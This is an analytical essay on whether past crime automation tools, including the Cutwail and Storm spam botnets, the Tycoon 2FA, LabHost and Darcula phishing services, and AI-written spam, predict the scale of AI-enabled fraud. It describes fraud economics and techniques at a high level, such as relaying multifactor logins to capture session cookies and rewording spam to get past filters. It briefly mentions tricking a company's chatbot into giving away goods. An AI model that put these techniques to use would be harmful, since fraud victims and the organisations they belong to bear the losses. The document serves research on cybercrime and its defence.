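# What past crime automation tools predict about the scale of AI-enabled fraud

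## How fraud works as a chain of steps, and what the continuity thesis claims

Fraud is taking money or property by deception. Much of it now reaches people through a phone or a computer, such as a text message about an unpaid parcel fee, a website that copies a bank's, or a stranger who sends friendly messages for some weeks and then brings up an investment that does not exist. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) puts US consumers' fraud losses at $12.5 billion for 2024.

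Offenders have long bought and rented tools to commit fraud. A crime automation tool is software, or a rented service, that does part of a crime which previously took skill or labour. Botnets, which are networks of infected computers under remote control, sent billions of spam messages, and phishing kits let people with no knowledge of web design imitate a bank's website. Generative AI, which writes text, clones voices and produces images on request, could be the latest such tool. The continuity thesis is the claim that generative AI makes existing frauds cheaper, more frequent or more convincing, but does not create new kinds of fraud. If that is right, the record of the older tools should help us estimate how much AI-enabled fraud to expect. But a tool that makes one part of a fraud easier may leave the rest as hard as before, so this section first describes the parts.

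### The chain

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire, England, set up a website that impersonated Love2shop, a seller of gift vouchers. He bought Google adverts so that his copy appeared above the real site in search results, and took it down a week later, having made £6,000. When police arrested him they found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000 between them, presumably from other scams as well. He had put £200,000 of this into cryptocurrency. Collier and Clayton (2022) tell the story in *A “sophisticated attack”?* because they think the judge was wrong to call the fraud sophisticated.

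The case contains nearly every step of an ordinary online fraud. An offender obtains tools and contact data, reaches people, deceives them, takes a payment, then moves the money somewhere it can be spent. This last step, the cash-out, often depends on money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A fraud can also skip steps, as the Lincolnshire schoolboy's did. He needed no list of names for his voucher site because adverts brought the victims to him.

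Other sources divide the chain differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* lists three steps: the "ping" (outreach), the "zing" (an appeal to emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). These are roughly what the victim experiences. Sundriyal and colleagues, who study offenders' forums, include more of the work that victims don't see. Their six stages are technical capability, data acquisition, the sharing of techniques, identity forgery, execution and extraction, and they warn that a scheme need not go through them in order.

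### The arithmetic of losses

However one divides the chain, the money lost obeys a simple accounting identity:

*losses = people contacted × share who respond × share of responders who pay × average loss − amounts blocked or recovered*

The two shares multiplied together give the conversion rate, the share of people contacted who end up paying. (Where the offender wants passwords and not money, the conversion rate counts the people who hand those over.)

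In a hypothetical campaign, an offender sends messages to a million people. One in a hundred replies, one in fifty of those who reply pays, and the average payment is $1,000. Banks stop or recover a quarter of the money. A new tool then lets the offender contact ten times as many people at the same cost.

| | Before the tool | Tenfold contacts, all else equal | Tenfold contacts, other factors move |
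|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who respond | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Share of responders who pay | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Average loss | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Blocked or recovered | $50,000 (25%) | $500,000 (25%) | $240,000 (40%) |
| Losses | $150,000 | $1,500,000 | $360,000 |

Losses rise tenfold in the middle column and 2.4-fold in the last. Ordinary changes are enough to produce the smaller increase: filters catch more of the messages, people who have seen the trick before ignore it, the extra names on the list are worse prospects than the first million, and the bank notices a pattern.

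When attempted fraud grows tenfold, losses grow exactly tenfold only if the share blocked stays the same. If a bank's fraud team can stop at most $50,000, a rise in attempted fraud from $200,000 to $2 million would increase losses from $150,000 to $1.95 million, a thirteenfold rise.

Multiplication can also work in the offender's favour. A tool that raises each of the four factors by half raises the gross take about fivefold, which is more than most single improvements would. This is a serious reason to doubt that AI will affect fraud the way spam software did, since spam software mainly affected the number of people contacted. OpenAI describes one network of scammers that used ChatGPT to translate and write conversations with targets and to produce images of forged passports and legal notices, uses that cover at least two steps of the chain.

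The identity leaves out cost, which is what most crime automation tools change first. Cheaper messages add to losses only if offenders send more of them in response, or if people who previously found fraud unprofitable take it up. Halving the cost of a message should change very little if it is already close to zero, but a large fall in cost might change a good deal if the main expense is a person typing to one victim for weeks.

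### From skilled individuals to rented services

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how offenders came to depend on tools they did not make. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own software and broke into corporate and government networks. In the 1990s, the web brought in a larger number of novices, who ran other people's programs with little idea of how they worked. A market in tools developed, and because the tools were hard to use, a second market developed in helping customers use them.

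Zeus is malicious software that steals banking credentials. After someone leaked it publicly, it was free, but many people who had a copy could not operate it and paid others to configure and maintain it. Sellers of this kind of help found it more profitable to rent out the tool and the labour as a package. This is crime-as-a-service, in which specialists rent tools, data or labour to other offenders, and it has shaped most cybercrime since the 2000s. For example, a customer can rent a botnet without knowing how the computers in it were infected.

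When criminals rent a service, the work moves to the people who run it, and most of that work turned out to be dull. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters, services that knock a website offline for a fee, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from underground forums. The providers spent most of their time keeping servers up, answering complaints, moderating users and replacing accounts that payment companies had closed. The work was tedious and earned little respect from other hackers, since people noticed it only when it failed, and this pushed providers towards quitting. One lost all motivation after almost a year and left.

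This study is about booters, which are not frauds, and it includes only eleven interview sessions, so it is weak evidence about the daily work of a scam operation. But a fraud business also has to keep servers running, answer customers of a sort and replace accounts. Hughes and colleagues regard automating this "boring" logistical work, including cash-out, as a key barrier to scale for many criminal businesses. The booter providers had generally not automated it because they lacked the skill. Collier and Clayton add that the few who could gained a huge advantage and often ended up leasing capacity to their rivals. If AI does change the economics of cybercrime, it is more likely to do so through this work than by writing clever attacks.

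Offenders are now highly specialised. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers and street criminals, many of whom work together in what amount to criminal firms. Sundriyal and colleagues tried to measure the division of labour on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. They assigned nine fraud-related communities to their six stages and traced 50,761 accounts across them from February 2018 to January 2026. They found that 71.6% of the accounts appeared in only one stage, while the 8.8% that appeared in three or more wrote 48.4% of everything posted. The 71.6% figure probably overstates how specialised offenders are, because an account that posts once can only appear in one stage, and because talking about a step is different from carrying it out. The evidence that a fairly small group connects the stages is harder to dismiss.

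A new tool can spread fast, since one competent adopter can serve hundreds of customers who never learn to use it. But it reaches one speciality at a time, and an offender who rents it still has to buy everything else the fraud requires.

### Six things that govern growth

Some cybercrimes grow into large industries and most do not. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Silicon den* to explain the difference by treating offenders as entrepreneurs. On the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they compare the offenders' position to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its own profits.

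The framework has six parts. *Preconditions* are whatever must exist before the crime can begin. Phishing for online banking passwords, for example, required online banking. *Barriers to entry* are the skills or resources that a newcomer needs. Once a few people have succeeded, the crime needs a *pathway to scale*, such as a service that others can rent. *Bottlenecks* slow a growing operation, for example when there are too few accounts to receive the money or too few people to answer the victims. The fifth part covers *defenders*, such as banks, platforms and police, and why they are absent or ineffective. The sixth, *saturation*, is the fall in returns per attempt as more offenders compete for the same victims, accounts or channels, which eventually limits growth.

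The framework's factors correspond quite well to the terms of the loss identity. A lower barrier to entry brings in more offenders, who contact more people. A shortage of accounts limits how much money offenders can collect, however many victims are willing to pay. Defenders determine much of the final deduction, and saturation lowers the shares of people who respond and pay. Most of the alarming predictions about AI concern barriers to entry and pathways to scale. Whether losses follow depends heavily on the other factors, which these predictions tend not to cover.

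Anderson and colleagues drew the framework from case studies and say only that it may help to predict which new crimes will succeed. Analysts can use it to decide where to look, but they need measurements to estimate how fast a crime will grow or when it will reach saturation. Hughes and colleagues, who apply the same framework to AI, stress that criminal innovators face a harsh environment, in which many experiments fail before they scale and those that survive take a long time to mature. If a new tool has little effect in its first few years, that is therefore weak evidence that it will never matter.

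### Two forms of the continuity thesis

People who say that AI brings "nothing new" to fraud may mean one of two things. The weak form of the continuity thesis is that AI-enabled frauds are the same kinds of fraud as before. The strong form adds that losses keep rising or falling at about the rate expected from the trend before generative AI.

Several sources support the weak form. Writing months before the release of ChatGPT, Collier and Clayton argued that most supposed innovations in cybercrime changed its volume, delivery or business model but left the core crime much the same. They also noted that the security industry tends to coin a new word for each change, such as "vishing" for phishing by voice call, "smishing" for text messages and "quishing" for QR codes. An investigator speaking at an OpenAI event in October 2025 similarly described criminals' use of AI as "fitting AI into an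 existing scam playbook". Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, Hughes and colleagues found no discussion of genuinely new markets or targets beyond speculation about news stories. This evidence is partial, because OpenAI sees the misuse of its own products and the forums show the lower end of the trade better than they show professional gangs.

*ScamGPT* (2025), a primer on generative AI and fraud, describes AI as a force multiplier for existing tactics but says it also enables new types of scam. Whether this contradicts the weak form depends on what counts as a new kind of fraud. A workable definition classifies fraud by who is deceived, what false belief the fraud relies on, and what the victim gives up. By that definition, using a cloned voice to beg a grandmother for bail money is an old kind of fraud, because people made the same call with their own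 voices. A fraud whose victim is software, such as talking a company's chatbot into giving away goods, is much more plausibly new. Cases like this would be strong evidence against the weak form if they had no counterpart before AI and were causing real losses outside the laboratory.

This definition makes the weak form of the thesis easy to satisfy. Suppose that weeks of personal conversation with a victim used to cost an offender more than a $50 theft would bring in, and that AI makes such thefts profitable. The definition counts this as an old kind of fraud, even though many of the victims would not otherwise have been targeted. Because the weak form is compatible with cases like this, it is probably true but not very informative about scale.

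The strong form is riskier. A rise in losses or in the number of victims would count against it if the rise were clearly above the earlier trend and larger than the usual year-to-year variation. Researchers would still have to rule out changes in how people report fraud, and other causes such as new payment systems. The case for AI as the cause would be stronger if growth were concentrated where AI helps most, for example in languages that few scammers used to write well. The World Economic Forum expected a surge in scams in 2026, with fraud overtaking ransomware as the leading cyber-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI fuels surge in online fraud risks in 2026*. That forecast is inconsistent with the strong form, but it relies on what executives are worried about and does not measure losses. The forum posts don't settle the matter either. Hughes and colleagues conclude that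 AI has so far brought "an intensification and scaling" of crime-as-a-service and not a rupture, but their finding is about how offenders organise themselves, and losses could double without that organisation changing.

AI could be causing substantial losses that would not otherwise have happened, even if the trend in fraud losses is unbroken. Older tools drove the earlier growth, and if their effect was wearing off, AI may have kept the trend going.

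Neither form implies that the problem is small. The weak form would still hold if losses jumped tenfold, provided the frauds were familiar ones. Under the strong form, losses of $10 billion that had been growing at 20% a year would reach about $25 billion after five more years without any break in the trend. Online crime is the obvious precedent. According to Anderson and colleagues, it made up more than half of all property crime in developed countries by 2021, and a good part of it consisted of old deceptions that criminals could now use to reach people more cheaply.

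## Spam and rented botnets

Email spam is the best-measured example of a tool that made reaching people almost free. Much spam advertises real, if dubious, goods, but the same botnets also carried phishing, malicious software and job adverts for money mules. Researchers have studied two large spam botnets from the inside, reading the records of one and rewriting the messages of the other. Together, the two studies show what spam cost to send and roughly what it earned.

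### Inside Cutwail

The Cutwail botnet appeared in 2007, and by one estimate it sent 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues traced 30 of its control servers and asked their hosting companies to take them down (*The Underground Economy of Spam*, 2011). More than 20 went offline, and in August 2010 some of the companies gave the researchers access to 16 servers, with records going back to June 2009.

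Cutwail's operators seem to have bought most of their machines from other criminals, who specialised in infecting computers and sold "loads", or installations of a customer's program on those computers. A thousand loads cost about $13 in Asia, $35 in Europe and $125 in the United States. India had 38% of Cutwail's machines, possibly because loads there were cheap. Each infected computer contacted a control server, which sent it a message template and a list of addresses. The computer then sent the emails itself and reported which ones had got through.

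On an average day about 121,000 machines were online, an approximate figure because the researchers counted internet addresses. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that acquiring that many machines cost between $1,500 and $15,000. The operators had to keep paying for replacements because machines constantly dropped out. Spammers reported that a botnet could lose half its machines in a day.

Customers who rented the Cutwail botnet logged in to a website, in Russian or English, where they wrote a message, picked a mailing list and set a start time. They had a manual and a support team. The researchers took prices from a complete copy of Spamdot.biz, a forum where spammers traded. Small customers paid $100 to $500 per million messages. Those with bigger campaigns could rent a botnet capable of 100 million messages a day for $10,000 a month. At full use, that was about $3.33 per million, at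 most a thirtieth of what small customers paid.

The seized servers had tried to send 1.7 trillion messages, and the recipients' mail servers accepted 517 billion of them, or 30.3%. Since the researchers had only half to two-thirds of Cutwail's active control servers, the true totals were higher. Of the failures, 53.3% were messages to nonexistent addresses.

Some customers who rented the Cutwail botnet were much better at spam than others. The customer with the most capacity, who rented eight installations, sent about 2,600 messages a day from each active machine, while another with a single installation sent about 342,000 per machine. Part of the difference came from how they divided up the work, but the most successful customers also had their own lists of valid addresses that nobody else was mailing. The large customer appeared to be using the default lists. Renting Cutwail removed the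 need to build a botnet, but good contact data was still scarce.

Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate that the operators made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million from June 2009 onwards. The lower figure is almost exactly what 517 billion accepted messages would bring in at the monthly rental rate, so it may be closer to revenue than to profit. Even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of a cent per accepted message. Both figures cover only what the operators made by renting out the botnet. Their customers' victims may have lost far more, but the servers held no record of those losses.

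### What 350 million messages sold

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated a different botnet, called Storm, to find out what happens after a mail server accepts a message. Storm's master servers sent instructions to the spamming machines through a middle layer of infected computers. The researchers ran eight of these middle machines and altered the instructions passing through them, so that links in the spam led to their own harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Nobody received extra spam as a result.

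Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping basket, mostly with "male-enhancement" products, but got an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each such attempt as a sale, although they could not tell whether the visitor would have completed the purchase. They excluded visits from the automated programs that security companies use to inspect links, which made up most of the traffic. The results cover 26 days in March and April 2008.

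| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, just under $100 each. Kanich and colleagues estimated that about 1.5% of Storm passed through their machines, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have made around $7,000 a day. If it had run continuously at its active rate, it would have made $3.5 million a year. An IBM security specialist had claimed, in a widely quoted remark, that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day". For the pharmacy campaign, at least, that was a hundred or more times too high.

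Storm also sent fake greeting cards inviting people to download a program that would have infected their computers, but the researchers replaced it with a harmless one. According to the project page for CCIED's *Spamalytics*, one card in 265,000 led to an infection, while one pharmacy message in about 12.5 million led to a purchase. The card's conversion rate was nearly fifty times as high, presumably because people agree more readily to a free download than to a $100 order. This difference within a single botnet supports the researchers' strong warning against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

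### The cost of a sale

Combining Storm's conversion rate with the prices from Spamdot.biz goes against that advice and mixes different botnets and years (2008 and 2010). The result is still informative, but only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Storm needed 12.4 million messages to make one sale. Sending them would cost about $41 at the monthly rental rate of $3.33 per million, or over $1,200 at the cheapest per-message rate. SpamIt, the pharmacy programme linked to the forum, paid spammers a 40% commission, so a sale of about $100 earned them roughly $40. A customer renting by the month would roughly break even, and one paying per message would lose more than $1,100 on each sale.

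How the sellers counted messages makes a large difference here. If their prices applied only to messages that mail servers accepted, a sale would take about 3 million, and renting would look quite profitable:

| Rental price | Cost per sale, counting all attempts | Cost per sale, counting accepted messages |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a month for 100 million a day | $41 | $10 |
| $100 per million | $1,240 | $295 |
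| $500 per million | $6,200 | $1,480 |

The sample was also only 28 purchases, so chance alone could move the $41 figure to anywhere between about $29 and $62. Even with these uncertainties, nobody could have made money from pharmacy spam by paying the per-million price. Perhaps the people who did pay it wanted something worth more than a commission on pills. Phishing was the most common use of the Cutwail installations, and a single stolen bank login could be worth much more than $40.

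Kanich and colleagues reached a similar view. They started from a retail price of just under $80 per million emails, which they said would have to fall twentyfold before renting a botnet made sense. They suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, because its address lists closely matched the ones used to spread Storm. The owners' main cost would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

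The same paper reports that posting adverts to a thousand people cost $250 to $1,000 and drew a response from 2.15% of them, which is $12 to $47 per response. Spam at the monthly rental rate was at least 75,000 times cheaper per message, but a sale still cost about $41. A response is not quite a sale, but the two costs are surprisingly close given the gap in price per message. The low price of spam probably explains much of this. Advertisers who have to pay for stamps write only to likely customers. A spammer pays almost nothing per message, and so has a reason to keep going until the next million messages barely cover their cost. By then the recipients include dead addresses and people who have already ignored the same advert many times. This saturation can use up nearly all of a fall in costs.

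The best-known earlier figure supports the same conclusion, although Kanich and colleagues call it anecdotal. In 2003 the *Wall Street Journal* investigated a spammer who was said to have made one sale per 2,800 messages in a campaign of ten million. Storm's conversion rate five years later was about 4,500 times lower. Cutwail's customers attempted 170,000 times as many messages as that spammer's campaign in little more than a year, and the botnet's operators earned a few million dollars. A 2003 forecast of spam revenue that multiplied the future number of messages by the 2003 conversion rate would have been too high by a factor of thousands.

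### Blacklists, filters and the McColo shutdown

Conversion rates were low partly because defenders stopped most of the messages. Their first defence was the blacklist, a shared and constantly updated list of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. Mail servers can use it to refuse a message without reading it. Blacklists made it hard to send spam from a fixed set of computers, and Kanich and colleagues credit them with pushing spammers towards botnets, which supplied new addresses. But blacklists caught 12.8% of Cutwail's machines within an hour of their coming online, 46.4% within three hours and about 75% within six.

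Content filters check the messages that get past blacklists for words typical of spam or for close copies of known spam. Botnet operators responded by having their software vary each message, filling gaps in a template with random names and phrases. They also sent more messages to make up for those that were blocked, so some of the growth in spam was a reaction to filtering rather than a sign that spam was working better.

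By 2008 large email providers had very good spam filters. When Kanich and colleagues had Storm send its pharmacy spam to test accounts, fewer than one message in 14,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. Spammers knew about the filters, and on Spamdot.biz addresses at free webmail services sold for about half the price of ordinary ones. The people who followed links in Storm's spam probably came disproportionately from the many smaller domains that appeared to have no effective filtering. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States, which the researchers attribute mostly to differences in filtering and in how much people had learned about spam.

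Defenders also went after the botnets themselves. On 11 November 2008, the internet providers serving McColo, a hosting company in California, cut it off. McColo hosted the control servers for six major botnets, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009). Without instructions from those servers, the infected machines stopped sending spam. Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70%. Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blacklists, recorded a drop of about 60% in attempted deliveries and noted that other reports ranged from 5% to 90%.

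This range probably arose because people measured at different points. Those who counted messages after blacklist filtering saw little change, because the blacklist had already been stopping most of the spam that disappeared. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* confirmed this with the incoming email of a medium-sized British internet provider. According to the summary in Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009), most of the fall came at the first stage of filtering, which rejected mail from blacklisted machines and mail to addresses that didn't exist. The amount of spam reaching the last stage, where software scanned the content, fell much less, so many users will hardly have noticed that more than half of the world's spam had gone.

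Spam recovered within months of McColo's closure. Google reported in January 2009 that spam had risen 156% from its low point, which would put it at about three-quarters of the earlier level. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March. Cutwail, one of the botnets the closure disrupted, reached its peak share of world spam six months afterwards. Rebuilding was cheap because the shutdown removed servers but left the software, the customers and the market in infected machines.

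Filtering seems to have had a more lasting effect. Stone-Gross and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Symantec that spam made up more than 89% of all email in 2010. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports a share of 44.99% for 2025. The two companies see different email and may define spam differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but these differences can't explain all of it. There were about eight spam messages for every legitimate one in 2010, and about four for every five in 2025. These ratios don't measure the absolute number of spam messages, however. If people and companies now send ten times as much legitimate email as in 2010, the amount of spam has hardly changed.

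### What AI-written text changes

Generative AI has little effect on the cost of sending spam, which was already close to zero, and could even raise it. Suppose that having a language model write a separate message for each recipient costs a hundredth of a cent. That is $100 per million messages, thirty times the cost per million of renting a botnet for a month in 2010. Pharmacy spam at Storm's conversion rate earned about $3 in commission per million messages, so personalised messages would have to sell vastly better to cover that cost. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found a nearly threefold rise in clicks in an experiment with 7,700 people, which would not be enough. It is much cheaper to have a model write a few hundred versions of a message and to send each version to thousands of people.

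Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, AI wrote 51% of the spam in its sample. Barracuda, which sells email security, worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago on a large collection of spam and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained software to recognise AI-written text, then measured how often it wrongly flagged emails by running it on those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Almost no spammer was using AI then, so nearly every email it flagged from that period was a false alarm. Some of the emails looked like reworded versions of one another, as if the senders were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks.

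The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency than those written by people. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were using AI mainly to evade filters and to remove errors and typos. Spammers were already using Cutwail's templates to evade filters in 2010, though more crudely.

It is harder to establish how much rephrasing spam with a language model weakens filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier research in which filters that rely on fixed rules and keywords did significantly worse on rephrased messages, as one would expect of filters that look for repetition. But defenders can use language models too. The same paper presents a collection of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants, and uses it to test Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Both models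 recognised phishing well without any special training, but they had trouble telling spam from legitimate email, and their performance depended on whether they also saw details such as the sender.

Better wording also cannot get an email delivered to an address that does not exist or accepted from a blacklisted machine. Of the messages that Cutwail failed to deliver, over half had bad addresses and 16.9% were blocked by blacklists, while only 3.5% were rejected because a mail server had flagged the content. That last figure understates what a spammer could gain from better text, because most content filtering happens after a server has accepted a message. Spammers have avoided blacklists by getting a trusted company to send the message for them. Kaspersky reports that some spam in 2025 arrived as genuine notifications from Google's services and as invitations to join an organisation on OpenAI's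 platform. This method exploits the sender's reputation and does not depend on AI-written text.

Spam's share of email fell by 2.28 percentage points in 2025, by Kaspersky's count, even though AI was by then writing about half of the spam that Barracuda saw. If AI were making mass email much more profitable, one might expect more of it. The share did rise to 49.26% in the last quarter, which Kaspersky says was unusual compared with recent years. Neither company can count the spam that its own filters miss, which is where AI ought to have the largest effect. Reports from the public are also incomplete, because mail systems sometimes block the reports people try to forward to APWG, an industry group that collects phishing emails (*Phishing Activity Trends Report*, 2026).

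So far, AI has spread quickly through spam without visibly increasing the amount of it. The 51% figure doesn't mean that AI causes half of the harm from spam, or even any of it. Many of these emails would have been sent without AI, but with worse grammar.

Barracuda also found that AI wrote only 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025. In this fraud, someone poses as, for example, a company's executive or supplier to obtain a bank transfer. If writing had been what held offenders back, the share would probably be higher, because each message is potentially worth thousands of dollars and the cost of having a model write it is negligible by comparison. Offenders may have been slow to adopt AI, or the detectors may do worse on short messages. It is also possible that writing a short, polite request for an urgent payment was never difficult for offenders.

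## Phishing kits and phishing subscriptions

A phishing email that asks for a bank password has to lead to a page where the victim can type it. Building such a page by hand takes some web design, a server to host it and a program that collects what people enter. A phishing kit supplies these ready-made, usually with a way to hide the page from security companies.

Early kits were often free because they gave someone else a copy of the data their users stole, and the users did not always know this. *There Is No Free Phish* (Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, 2008) examined kits that circulated free among criminals and others found on live phishing sites. Many contained hidden code that sent the victims' data to a third party. Beginners who hosted the pages and sent the messages were in effect unpaid labour for whoever planted the code. The paper concluded that kits had two classes of victims: the people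 who typed in their details and the inexperienced phishers who used the kits.

A password stolen with a copied page became much less useful once many services adopted multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone. Newer kits get round it by relaying the login. The victim's password and code pass through the offender's server to the real service, which sends back a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. The kit keeps a copy, and anyone who has it can use the account. As Microsoft explains in *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), changing the password does not help unless someone also ends the open sessions.

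A relay has to run constantly and keep up with changes to the real login pages, so it suits a subscription better than a one-off download. Phishing-as-a-service is a kit sold by subscription, with hosting, updates and customer support. Subscribers still have to trust the supplier. According to the FBI's *Phishing Domains Associated with LabHost PhaaS Platform Users* (2025), details stolen through LabHost, a large service that police closed in 2024, went to LabHost's own servers before the customer saw them.

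### Tycoon 2FA

Tycoon 2FA went on sale in August 2023. Cloudflare (2026), an internet company whose services Tycoon's operators abused, describes the kit as a probable offshoot of an older one called Dadsec. Prices started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. Customers got a control panel with imitations of Microsoft and Google login pages, hosting, web addresses that changed every few days, and a list of the logins that had worked.

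By March 2026, sending phishing emails and running fake login pages had become separate businesses. Tycoon 2FA did not send emails, so its customers had to arrange that elsewhere. That month Microsoft observed a campaign of 1.5 million messages, all probably sent with the same tool. Most of the links led to Tycoon 2FA pages, but others led to pages run by two rival services.

Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) reports that by mid-2025, Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in a single month. This percentage is hard to reconcile with the company's other figures. If 30 million emails were 62% of the total, the total would be about 48 million a month. But Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counts 2.4 to 2.7 billion phishing emails a month, of which 30 million is little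 more than 1%.

The 62% therefore probably refers to a narrower category, perhaps phishing that captures login sessions. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) gives Tycoon 2FA a higher share, 89% in spring 2025, but only of the phishing-as-a-service activity that Barracuda saw. Tycoon 2FA was clearly far ahead of its rivals, but it was not sending most of the world's phishing.

Microsoft estimates that Tycoon 2FA's messages reached over 500,000 organisations a month, but this figure counts targets rather than victims. It puts the number of distinct victims since 2023 at 96,000, including more than 55,000 Microsoft customers. Shadowserver, a security non-profit that took part in the operation against the service, repeats the 96,000 figure in *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* (2026) but also mentions unauthorised access to "nearly 100,000 organisations". These are probably the same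 count, because if the 96,000 victims were individual employees, nearly every one of them would have had to work for a different organisation.

### Victims per subscriber

Tycoon 2FA had about 2,000 users when the operation took place, according to Trend Micro's *Europol, Microsoft, TrendAI™ and Collaborators Halt Tycoon 2FA Operations*. That is 48 victims per user over two and a half years, or between one and two a month. The true average is probably lower, because some users responsible for earlier victims will have stopped subscribing by then.

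LabHost was less technically ambitious but reached far more people. It operated from 2021 until April 2024, called itself a "one-stop shop for phishing", and imitated banks, postal services and government agencies. Its users defrauded at least a million people in 91 countries of at least £100 million, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created ‘one-stop shop for phishing’ jailed*. The BBC's *Mastermind of 'one-stop shop' fraud website with one million victims jailed* reports that many of those users had no technical skills.

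Sources disagree about how many users the platform had. The Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* reports 2,000 registered, paying users at the start of 2024. The FBI puts the number at about 10,000, and The Irish Post (2025) at nearly 13,000. The larger figures probably include everyone who ever signed up.

LabHost's income helps show how long its users stayed. The police say that it received just under £1 million and that a worldwide membership cost £200 to £300 a month. At those prices, £1 million buys between 3,300 and 5,000 months of membership, which averages about two months each for 2,000 users or two weeks each for 10,000. Cheaper memberships would lengthen these times somewhat, but most customers can't have stayed for long, and a fairly small number of regulars probably did much of the damage.

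The Darcula network sent text messages about things like undelivered parcels, using software called Magic Cat that its developer rented out by the week. Journalists at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK spent over a year investigating the network. As they recount in *Svindelsentralen* (2026), they posed as a new scammer who needed help, attended a four-week fraud course and reconstructed the software. They and the security company mnemonic found about 600 operators. According to heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*, people clicked on the network's links 13 million times over seven months in 2023 and 2024, and 884,000 entered their card details, or about one for every 15 clicks.

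People who enter a card number do not always lose money. According to interest.co.nz, 59,000 people in New Zealand clicked and the operators collected 10,755 valid cards, but they obtained the one-time code needed to add a card to a phone's digital wallet for only 1,410 (13%) of these. Offenders can misuse a card in other ways, but adding it to a digital wallet is the most convenient.

| Service | Users | Victims | Victims per user | Price of the tool per victim |
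|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabHost, 2021–2024 | 2,000 to 10,000 | at least 1,000,000 | 100 to 500 | about $1 |
| Darcula, seven months | 600 | 884,000 | about 1,470 | up to NZ$5 |
| Tycoon 2FA, 2023–2026 | 2,000 | 96,000 | 48 | up to $230 |

The prices for Darcula and Tycoon 2FA are upper estimates because they assume that every user paid for the whole period. Darcula's victims entered a card number, whereas Tycoon 2FA's lost control of an account, often a work email account. An offender can use such an account to send a genuine-looking invoice to a business partner. One diverted payment could cover the subscription for years, which would explain why Tycoon 2FA's customers were willing to pay so much more per victim.

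Lighthouse, another service for text-message phishing, is not in the table because there is no reliable count of its customers. Google sued its operators in November 2025. The complaint describes more than 600 website templates imitating over 400 organisations, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google's *A dual strategy* puts the number of victims at over a million in more than 120 countries. This may be a count of visitors, because Paubox's *Google sues Chinese SMS scammers behind Lighthouse phishing kit* cites a firm that found 200,000 Lighthouse websites "attracted" over a million victims in 121 countries in 20 days. Paubox also gives an estimate that Chinese text-phishing groups compromised between 12.7 million and 115 million US payment cards from July 2023 to October 2024. That ninefold range is too wide to support a forecast on its own.

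Users differ widely around all of these averages, though there is little direct evidence that activity is concentrated among a few of them. SC Media's *Massive credit card theft conducted by Darcula PhaaS* describes one user in Thailand who sent an unusually high volume of messages. Together with the short memberships at LabHost, this makes it likely that doubling the number of subscribers would fall well short of doubling the harm, because most of the new subscribers would try the service for a few weeks and give up.

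### Volume and harm

The servers that Stone-Gross and colleagues obtained from the Cutwail botnet recorded 87.7 billion sent messages in less than a month of 2010. That is roughly 3,000 times the 30 million Tycoon 2FA emails Microsoft blocked in one of the service's busiest months.

The two counts are not directly comparable. Cutwail's comes from the sender's own records and covers every sort of spam, while Microsoft's covers only the messages that Microsoft itself received and recognised as leading to Tycoon 2FA. Even if Microsoft saw only a tenth of the Tycoon 2FA messages, Cutwail's count would still be 300 times the Tycoon 2FA total.

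Cutwail and Tycoon 2FA nevertheless earned their operators similar amounts. Cutwail's operators made a few million dollars in a little over a year. If all 2,000 of Tycoon 2FA's users had paid $350 every month, its operators would have made $8.4 million a year. They probably made much less, because LabHost's customers came and went quickly and Tycoon 2FA's may have done the same.

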